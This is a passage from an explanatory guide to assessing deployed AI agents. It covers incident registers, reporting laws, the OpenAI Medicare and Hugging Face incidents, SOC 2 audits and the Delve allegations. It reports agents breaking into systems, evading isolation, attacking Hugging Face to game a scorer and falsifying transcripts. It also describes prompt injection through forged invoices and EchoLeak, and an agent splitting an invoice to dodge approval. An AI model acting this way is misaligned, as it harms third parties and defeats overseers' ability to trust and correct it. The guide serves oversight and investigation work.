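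The assessor can also estimate d. The IT department could stage ten harmless faults over a quarter, such as a duplicate order that the payment software discards, and count how many reach the register. Another option is a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose alerts catch six incidents, people report five, and three appear in both lists. If the two channels work independently, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, and the register holds eight of them. The estimate will be too low if some incidents escape both channels for the same reason. For example, the cleaning company with the false bills would trigger no alert and have no reason to complain.

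### What an entry should hold

After the assessor's visit, the company could write this entry for the double payment:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The agent's server paid 1,150 euros twice for one invoice |
| System | Version 12 |
| Began | 6 May |
| Detected | 13 July, by the assessor |
| Time to detection | 68 days |
| Cause | The bank's reply timed out, and the harness sent the order again without checking the first |
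| Control that should have stopped it | None |
| Change made | Each order now has a unique reference, and the payment software refuses repeats |
| Check on the change | A staged timeout on 20 July led to one payment |
| Still unknown | Which invoice went unpaid |

The time to detection is often more informative than the loss, since it shows how long a worse fault could have continued. Calculating it requires exact dates. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft reporting form asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection without defining them. The "end" could be the day the company fixed the software or the day the supplier returned the money.

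Recording the cause of an incident as "human error" or "model error" is rarely enough, because the company can't tell from either label what to change. The assessor should also be suspicious of a register in which every incident has a known cause. For example, the company doesn't yet know which program sent the 4,900 euros, so it should leave the cause open in that entry.

The register should include near misses, in which something went wrong but a control or luck prevented the harm. If the payment software blocks an order to an unregistered account, the company loses nothing but learns that an invoice fooled the model and that the control works on a real forgery. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. An assessor should usually trust a register with 40 near misses and two small losses more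 than an empty one, provided that the same near miss doesn't keep recurring.

Grading incidents only by money lost would hide some of the most important ones. METR (2026) grades agent incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection. Suppose the invoice agent splits a genuine 8,000-euro invoice in two to avoid waiting for approval and enters the halves as separate purchases. The supplier gets the right amount and nobody loses anything, but the incident would score high on both scales.

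### What to report and what to keep

Incident reports from one company can warn others if they contain enough detail to explain what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other industries that trace an accident through a chain of causes. The researchers look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, though the researchers stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

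Suppose a forged invoice leads the agent to change a supplier's account and pay the forger. The harness passed the invoice to the model without marking it as untrusted, which is a system factor. The forgery and the agent's permission to edit supplier accounts are contextual factors. The model treated a line in the invoice as an instruction, which is an error of understanding. Each cause suggests a different fix, and a company that recorded the incident only as "prompt injection" might not make any of them.

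Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in every report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Parts without sensitive data, or a redacted copy | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times |
| System | Exact model and system version, and links to public documents | Change logs, details of training and tests, and secure access to the system itself |
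| Tools | Each tool's name, version and abilities, and what access it needs | What the agent tried to do with it, the errors, and the tool's state before and after |

EchoLeak shows why the right-hand column matters. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices omitted the details needed to tell why the assistant obeyed the instructions, so Ezell and colleagues could only list possible causes. They would have needed logs, the model's reasoning and the change history to judge whether the fix was adequate.

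Companies can lose this evidence through routine data deletion. Ezell and colleagues gave the example of Anthropic, which at the time deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default. Under such a rule, the invoice company's vendor would have deleted its copies of the calls from 6 May before the assessor asked for them in July. The researchers suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending that period when someone opens an investigation, and keeping logs longer from the start where incidents would be more likely or more severe, as is clearly the case with payments.

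The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as more analytical than the Commission's form. On the Commission's form, the reporter initially states what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. Under the OECD's framework, the reporter states at once whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error. The reporter also states how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted. The invoice company could use the OECD's questions in its own register, but it should allow "not yet known" as an answer, because staff may otherwise choose a category on the first day and later defend it.

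Under the OECD's definition, an incident has to cause harm, such as injury or damage to property. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". A company that adopted the definition and recorded only incidents would leave out every forgery its software blocked.

### Reporting duties in law

Legal duties to report start from narrower definitions still. Sidhu and colleagues compare the EU AI Act with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws for developers of the most advanced models:

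| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model against its developer | California's definition |
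| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | The state |

The 72-hour limit comes from the New York governor's announcement on signing the act in December 2025. California's act has applied since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its rules for those systems, so the article will have little practical effect until December 2027.

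The EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the two American acts set no minimum, so a developer could report an incident on time and have few logs left for investigators. After an incident, Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The invoice company could adopt the same rule, since its IT department will probably want to start by rebuilding the server that sent the 4,900 euros.

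Of the two definitions, only California's covers some events before they cause harm. It counts a model's deception if the deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior. An agent can still break into a government computer without meeting either definition if nobody gets hurt and the agent doesn't deceive its developer.

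### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament:

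| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

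OpenAI found the breach only through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and then took another 29 days to tell the agency. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The government then took over a week to inform its own senior officials.

The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or of deleted data. But the agency couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about, and for 12 weeks anyone else who found it could have used it too. A victim's logs also expire, so the longer an agency waits to hear of a breach, the more it has to rely on the intruder's account of what was taken.

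The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also criticised the delay, saying OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

A reporting deadline would have helped only a little. If OpenAI had been given 15 days from 12 August, the email would have arrived two weeks earlier, on 27 August. A deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. An assessor should therefore look at detection and reporting separately, and ask for the name and telephone number of each person the deployer would call. For the invoice company, that means someone at the bank, the insurer and each affected supplier. A test call would show whether the list is current.

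Australia has not yet settled what AI incident reporting it will require. The official text, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The Express Tribune's headline, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), presents mandatory reporting as decided. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review on 10 November but did not release the findings behind them, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) had reported in September that new AI laws would start in 2027.

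### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Medicare breach came to light after a much larger incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate and improvised a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

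OpenAI was slow to notice this as well. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates from OpenAI's own report. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. So on 18 July, OpenAI's incident records could have been honest without mentioning Hugging Face. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

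Hugging Face, the victim, had kept its own record of the incident. Its analysis identified about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Forlini found Hugging Face's report, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems, more specific than OpenAI's. OpenAI's report left out the prompt the company had given the agents.

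METR proposed that AI companies make it standard practice to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the investigations. A full investigation would cover what the agents did, why they did it, and which parts of their training led to it. This could take weeks or months, though a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several developers in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions.

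### How the investigators filled the gaps

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up spending six, over three visits. Their account of those visits is a rare public example of assessors testing whether an evidence file is complete:

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' runs | What the researchers could tell about coverage |
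|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more on request | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | The set held only a minority of the activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The set held over 90% of the activity on the board |

OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. That was a sensible way to find the most relevant runs, but it could not show how many others existed, so the researchers used the message board as a second record. During the second visit they drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the agent that had written each of those 15. They found the agent for only three messages, and a later, more careful search by OpenAI found it for six. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

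Before the second visit, the researchers had proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI kept using the existing set because the rest would take substantial time to collect, and the researchers agreed as long as they could describe the limitation. After they wrote in their second report that they might be missing important events, OpenAI collected the larger set using a simple search that the researchers could understand and check. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to an agent in the set.

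The researchers learned only on the third visit, from the additional transcripts, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsifications. The ones they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But more skillful falsifications would be harder to spot, and METR says it can't rule out having missed some. If the investigation had ended in July as planned, its report would have relied on transcripts without warning that agents had falsified some of them.

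Nobody could have read all the material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The researchers delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The reviewing agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Their analysis also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents under review. One description of a change to Hugging Face's code didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

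METR found no specific case in which the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. Message tracing is easier to trust than the model's summaries of why agents acted, because a person can check whether a message appears in a transcript. An assessor who has to use a model should at least choose one that took no part in the incident, and should plant a few known events in the material to test whether the model finds them.

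### Praise and criticism of the terms

METR's proposal in July had listed the access that investigators need, so it is possible to compare this with what they got in August:

| What METR's proposal called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for 7 to 13 July, by the third visit |
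| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the causes in training were out of scope |
| A judgment on the developer's planned remedies | None; also out of scope |

OpenAI set the dates, but the wider incident extended beyond them. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while the researchers' private report had over 100.

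METR still praised the arrangement, for which it took no payment apart from the computing credits. OpenAI provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts in the middle of its own investigation, its staff answered questions openly, and it twice invited the researchers back to correct weaknesses they had pointed out. METR called this "an excellent precedent". The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This gives readers some protection, because the researchers could have declined to say it.

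Critics objected that three people and six days were far too few, and that a company under investigation should not choose the period, limit the questions and edit the result. OpenAI could also choose not to invite METR next time. METR writes that it did not want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Some critics want a law giving investigators access after serious incidents whether or not the company agrees, as accident investigators have in aviation.

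The critics are right about the terms, but the findings still have value. The researchers published facts that embarrassed OpenAI and explained how they had measured the gaps in their data. An assessor can rely on the report for roughly what the agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July. The report can't support a claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem, because nobody outside OpenAI examined the remedies as part of this investigation.

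OpenAI said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to its own researchers. That may have been a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also prevented METR from testing how the model would behave in similar situations, and that limitation may be hard to undo. The invoice company faces a smaller version of the same choice with the server that sent the 4,900 euros. It should disconnect the server from the bank at once, then copy the disk and the record of running programs before anyone repairs the server.

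## What a SOC 2 report or AI certificate proves

The invoice company's evidence file also contains a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on the company's security controls. Sales staff send it to customers who ask whether the agent is safe. The opinion is favorable, but the assessor has since found three undocumented permissions and a double payment. The accountants may still have done their job properly, because reviewing security controls is a narrower task than judging whether the agent is safe.

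### How accountants make the report

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, publishes the criteria for SOC 2 reports in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The invoice company left out processing integrity, which matters most for an agent that pays invoices because it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorized.

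The criteria are general, so each company writes its own controls to meet them. The accountants then test those controls. The finished report has several parts with different writers:

| Part | Writer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The accountants | Whether the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signed statement that the description is accurate and the controls are sound |
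| System description | The company | The services, software and people that the report covers |
| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls; the accountants describe their tests and results | The detailed evidence behind the opinion |
| Other information | The company | Anything else it wants readers to know, on which the accountants give no opinion |

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For example, the accountants might confirm that on 31 March the payment software was set to block large payments that lacked a grant. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, usually three months to a year. This makes it much better evidence, because a company can correct its settings for one day.

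Accountants usually test a sample, which can miss rare failures. If they find a failure, they list it as an exception beside the test. They qualify their opinion only if the exceptions are serious enough, so a report with a favorable opinion can still list several failures.

The company can also exclude its suppliers' controls from its report. The invoice company's report excludes the model vendor, so a reader who wants to know about the vendor's security needs the vendor's own report. The vendor in turn relies on customers to carry out some controls, which accountants call complementary user entity controls (CUECs). For example, the vendor might assume that each customer limits what its agent can reach. The invoice company gave its agent a general finance role that let it edit the supplier register, and the vendor's report could still be accurate. Regulators expect customers to carry out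 CUECs, according to Forvis Mazars' *SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026).

### What a licensed accountant adds

The best defense of SOC 2 is that a licensed outsider tests whether the company's stated controls worked. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that only CPAs (licensed US accountants) can perform these examinations and that they must follow the AICPA's attestation standards. They can ask for internal records that the company would never send to a customer. One examination can also serve hundreds of customers who would otherwise each send their own questions.

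An honest Type II report is therefore real evidence. If the accountants chose 25 permission changes themselves and found an approval for each, the IT department probably does require approvals most of the time, which a written access policy couldn't show. The accountants also have a reason to follow the standards, since a firm that ignores them risks a complaint to its state licensing board.

### Scope, fees and unread reports

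The company chooses the system, the categories and the controls, and it pays the accountants. The invoice company could have a SOC 2 report that covers its customer website and never mentions the agent. Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't make a SOC 2 report worthless. But a company has much more freedom to choose what its SOC 2 report covers than what its annual accounts cover.

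Accountants also test controls rather than outcomes. Suppose one control is that a manager approves every large payment. The accountants would look up 25 payments, find 25 approvals and report no exceptions. They wouldn't check whether the money went to real suppliers for real work, so they would get the same result with the invoice company's approver, who missed eight of 20 bad requests.

Many buyers seem to stop checking a vendor once they have its SOC 2 report. In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Clarence Chio (2026) argues that buyers should ask whether a vendor does what its report claims, instead of whether it has a report. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking vendors, so he profits if buyers check more, and the evidence that they rarely read reports is mostly anecdotal. A Journal of Accountancy podcast adds that a SOC 2 report is not a certification,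 although companies often advertise it like one.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a startup, founded in 2023, whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. In December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred of its customers to say that a public spreadsheet had exposed their draft reports. The following March, some customers published an analysis of the drafts, *Delve*, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). They alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them without independent testing.

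The analysis covers 494 SOC 2 drafts, 259 of them Type II. One sentence about security software for employees' devices appears in 493 drafts. A shared sentence is weaker evidence than fully matching text, but news reports often cite this one to describe the drafts as nearly identical. DeepDelver also found the same tests and results throughout the Type II drafts. All 259 state that the accountants could not test the control on security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing each time.

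Some drafts reportedly contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its company. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the final reports and found that the text differed only in the auditor's digital signature. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's license number under the opinion.

The absence of incidents is less suspicious than it sounds. If each company had a 1% chance of an incident during its period, all 259 would avoid one about 7% of the time. But the drafts also state that none of the 259 companies lost a customer. If each had even a 10% chance of losing one, and the losses were independent, the chance that none did would be about one in 700 billion. The losses are not fully independent, but the statement is still very hard to believe.

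DeepDelver isn't a neutral source. Its members were dissatisfied customers, and the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate. But the group published links to the drafts, so others can check the counts themselves.

### Delve's response

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which the compliance blogger jcmunera dates to 20 March, the company says that it doesn't issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and form the final opinions. It describes its prewritten policies and board minutes as templates for customers to edit. It also argues that reports overlap because many companies adopt the same standard controls.

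That last argument explains a shared list of controls and some shared wording, but not why hundreds of companies had the same test results. By Delve's own account, customers receive a draft report before the auditors test anything, so any results in a draft can't have come from those tests. The auditors might have tested everything later and found that the draft happened to be correct. Their working papers could show whether they did, but the reports can't.

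About two weeks later, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, gave a second response in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, apologizing to customers and saying that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack, saying that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, stolen data and mixed it with fabricated claims. A theft would bear on the source's motives and conduct, but it wouldn't explain the text of the drafts.

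The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, had dropped the company. According to Analytics Drift, no regulator had taken formal action by 4 April. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed. Chio wrote in late May that the allegations were still unproven.

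The accounting profession responded by changing its own checks. CPA firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a selection of their work. In May, AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) listed the hours that firms spend on SOC 2 examinations as a risk factor. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the new guidance. Reviewers who see signs of trouble may compare the reports from several of a firm's SOC 2 examinations, often about five. If the firm used identical risk assessments and tests for different clients, the reviewer will probably find that it broke professional standards. AICPA staff planned to start contacting review team leaders on 1 June. The Journal of Accountancy article doesn't name Delve.

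### Fraud or a weak scheme

A defender of SOC 2 can reasonably point out that, if the allegations are true, the audit firms broke existing rules. The AICPA's standards require accountants to be independent, design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. Fraud also occurs in more closely supervised kinds of audit. The accountant Blake Oliver compares the affair to the case of BF Borgers, an audit firm that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged with fabricating audit documentation in more than 1,500 filings.

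But the scheme was bad at catching such firms. A copied report can look good until someone compares it with another, and a customer normally sees only its own vendor's report because the AICPA restricts who may read one. The AICPA now acknowledges that a peer reviewer often can't detect these problems from a single file. The public learned of the allegations from a leak. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* says it is unclear who checks the reports of private companies.

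The profession already knew about the risk. Weeks before DeepDelver's post, Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that in any five reports from some firms, only the client's logo would differ. O'Brien works for a firm that competes with cheap providers, so the claim calls for some caution. But a later AICPA article, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026), describes the pressures in enough detail to make it plausible. The article warns accountants about software companies that send them most of their clients, set their deadlines, or sell the examination at a fixed price as part of a package. An accountant who reports too many exceptions under such an arrangement could lose a large source of work.

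The affair therefore points to a weakness in the scheme even if the worst allegations turn out to be false. Comparing five reports should catch crude copying, though software could easily vary the wording. The records behind a test, such as the tickets for 25 permission changes, are harder to fake, especially if the reviewer chooses which ones to see.

Even without fraud, a SOC 2 report wouldn't prove safety. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), points out that a Type II report was never meant to guarantee security. It covers particular controls over a limited period. An honest accountant could examine the invoice company for a year without testing its agent with a forged invoice.

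### Certificates made for AI

Some newer schemes address AI directly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to manage its AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025.

| Scheme | What the examiner checks | How often | What it leaves open for the invoice agent |
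|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the company's stated controls operated | Usually once a year, looking back over several months | Whether those controls suit an agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a working process for managing AI | At least once a year, with a full renewal every three years | Whether this agent pays the right suppliers |
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards around an agent, and how the agent behaves in tests | A certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months | Later changes, and attacks the testers didn't try |

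ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check whether the company assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify which ones it applies. Certification should make it more likely that the company has a threat model and keeps it current. But the auditors don't have to test whether the invoice agent resists forged invoices. The company could run its process well and still miss that the agent has permission to edit the supplier register.

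The certificate also applies only within a stated scope. A certificate for "the development of customer analytics" is no evidence about an agent in the finance department. The certificate is usually a single page, so the assessor should also ask for the scope statement and the list of chosen controls.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements the general rules for certification bodies with requirements for auditing AI management systems, including what auditors need to know about AI. An accreditation body can check whether a certifier meets these requirements. A reader can therefore check whether an accredited certifier issued the certificate and whether its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. The standard makes incompetent audits less likely, but a certifier willing to issue certificates without examining the evidence could still do so until someone checks its files.

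AIUC-1 is closer to what the invoice company's customers want to know. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and it requires tests of the agent itself. If testers sent forged invoices to the live configuration and the payment software refused them, the results would be direct evidence for one of the claims in the safety case. The assessor would still need the full test record, because a certificate doesn't show how good the forgeries were.

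Even quarterly tests can be too infrequent for an agent that changes often. If testers examined version 12 on 1 June and planned to return on 1 September, a version 13 launched on 19 June would run for 74 days before anyone tested it under the scheme. The company could close this gap by requiring a new test before each launch.

AIUC also arranges insurance for agents. Insurers lose money if certified agents cause expensive accidents, so they have a reason to want strict tests. But they also want to sell policies, and a very strict standard would leave them with few customers. Claims data could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones. Until that comparison exists, the assessor should give more weight to the test results than to the certificate.

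### Reading the invoice company's report

The invoice company's SOC 2 Type II report covers security from 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026. The assessor can read the important parts in an hour or two by first looking for mentions of the agent.

**Checking that the agent is in scope.** The assessor searches the system description for the agent, its harness, the authorization server, the payment software and the supplier register. The description mentions "automated invoice processing" once, and lists the authorization server and the payment software. The assessor then checks the controls, because a company can describe a system that no control covers. Three apply to the agent. If none did, the assessor could use the report to learn about the IT department but not the agent.

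The categories need the same check. DeepDelver describes a leaked report in which the company claimed to have passed all five categories, but the report contained tests only for security. The invoice company claims only the security category, so its customers can't use the report as evidence that payments are accurate.

The period covered by the report ends on 31 March, and the company's claim about approvals starts on 1 April, so the two don't overlap. Companies often cover such gaps with a bridge letter, in which management states that nothing important has changed since the report. The accountants haven't examined that statement, and in this case it would be wrong from 19 June at the latest, when version 13 went live.

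**The exceptions matter as well as the opinion.** The opinion is favorable, but the accountants sampled 25 of the 400 permission changes the IT department made during the period and found no recorded approval for two. Management replied that someone had approved both orally. If the sample is typical, about 32 of the 400 changes lacked a recorded approval. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 104.

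This exception is the most useful thing in the report. The IT department gave the agent's account a general finance role that nobody had documented, and the accountants had already found that the department didn't always record approvals for such changes. The assessor should ask for the ticket for that role. A customer who read only the opinion would have missed the warning. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) similarly says that a thoughtful report with findings can tell readers more than a clean one.

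**Look at the tests.** KPMG, which performs these examinations itself, warns against tests that rely too heavily on asking staff questions, and against tests of a single case that can't show how a control worked over time. The three controls that apply to the agent show the difference:

| Control | What the accountants did | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The IT department approves every permission change | Inspected the tickets for 25 of 400 changes | Most changes had an approval, but some didn't |
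| The payment software blocks large payments without a grant | Tried one payment in March | The block worked that day |
| Approvers review each invoice before they approve it | Asked the finance manager | The finance manager said so |

The single trial in the second row is good evidence if the accountants also checked the history of the settings, because software applies the same rule every time unless someone changes it. People are less consistent, and the third row is almost worthless as evidence of careful approval. The assessor's own test with 20 planted requests is far more informative.

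The assessor should also look for signs that the accountants wrote the report for this company. A test result that doesn't match its control suggests that nobody read the page before signing it. In the leaked Delve drafts, for example, a control on cybersecurity insurance had a test result about security incidents. IANS recommends asking the accountants to confirm in writing that they designed and carried out their own tests, and asking how many clients the firm examines each year, since a handful of accountants can't properly examine a thousand companies.

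A written confirmation is only a statement, so the assessor should check some of the work. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten controls at random and see whether the evidence behind them exists and is current. The assessor can do the same with the controls in the report. For the permission changes, the assessor would ask the accountants which 25 they sampled, then ask the IT department for those tickets. If the department can't find them, the assessor should stop relying on the report until the accountants explain what they inspected.

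## The assessor's independence and access

To decide how far to trust the SOC 2 report, the assessor asked who paid the accountants, what they examined and when the audit period ended. Customers who read the assessor's own report need the same information about the assessor, because they can't see the evidence file and have to rely on the judgment of someone they didn't choose.

### What the assessor should disclose

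The report on the invoice company could include this statement:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the assessor? | The finance director chose; the company pays a fixed fee of 40,000 euros, whatever the verdict |
| What did the assessor see? | The bank's payment list, directly from the bank; the server's log of grants; the agent's live permissions; the vendor's copies of the agent's calls |
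| What did the assessor ask for and not get? | The model vendor's test transcripts, which the vendor refused to share |
| Which AI did the assessor use? | A model from the agent's own vendor, to sort the 5,100 small payments |
| Who could change the report? | The company could correct facts within five days and redact suppliers' bank details; nobody could block publication |
| When does the conclusion lapse? | When anything in version 13 changes, or on 31 December 2026 |

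A fixed fee removes one temptation, but the finance director, who has promised customers a safe agent, still has a reason to choose a lenient assessor. It would be better for the insurer or a group of customers to choose, even if the company still paid. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favorable auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor. Developers now usually grant access under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

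Readers can take too much reassurance from the word "unpaid". To judge an assessment, they also need to know who could edit the report, how long the assessor had access, and where its information came from. In September, METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

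The assessor should list specifically what they saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a list lets readers work out how much of the evidence the company wrote itself. The assessor should also list what they didn't see and why, because a vendor refusing to share a record is a different problem from the record never existing or nobody requesting it.

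The conclusion that the deployment is safe enough to keep using needs an expiry date, because it is a prediction and may not hold next year. Findings about past events, such as the agent paying an invoice twice in May, don't need one because they will still be true.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can give. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. They can rule out some faults in that system if the company has been honest with them. At AAL-2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company, so they are more likely to catch a public claim that internal records contradict. At AAL-3, they make still fewer assumptions. They can rule out deception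 serious enough to matter only at AAL-4.

In January 2026, the researchers described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. If they are right, no auditor can currently assure the public that a leading developer isn't hiding something important.

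Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits. They also recommend an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, which would constrain some of the same organizations.

An assessor who adopts these levels should give one for each claim rather than a single level for the whole audit. At the invoice company, the bank's payment list deserves a higher level than the log of grants, because the company's own IT department keeps that log.

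### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each of three kinds of independence from 0 to 3. Independence of the principal concerns who controls the auditor, independence of the substrate concerns which technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and independence of the evidence concerns who could have altered it.

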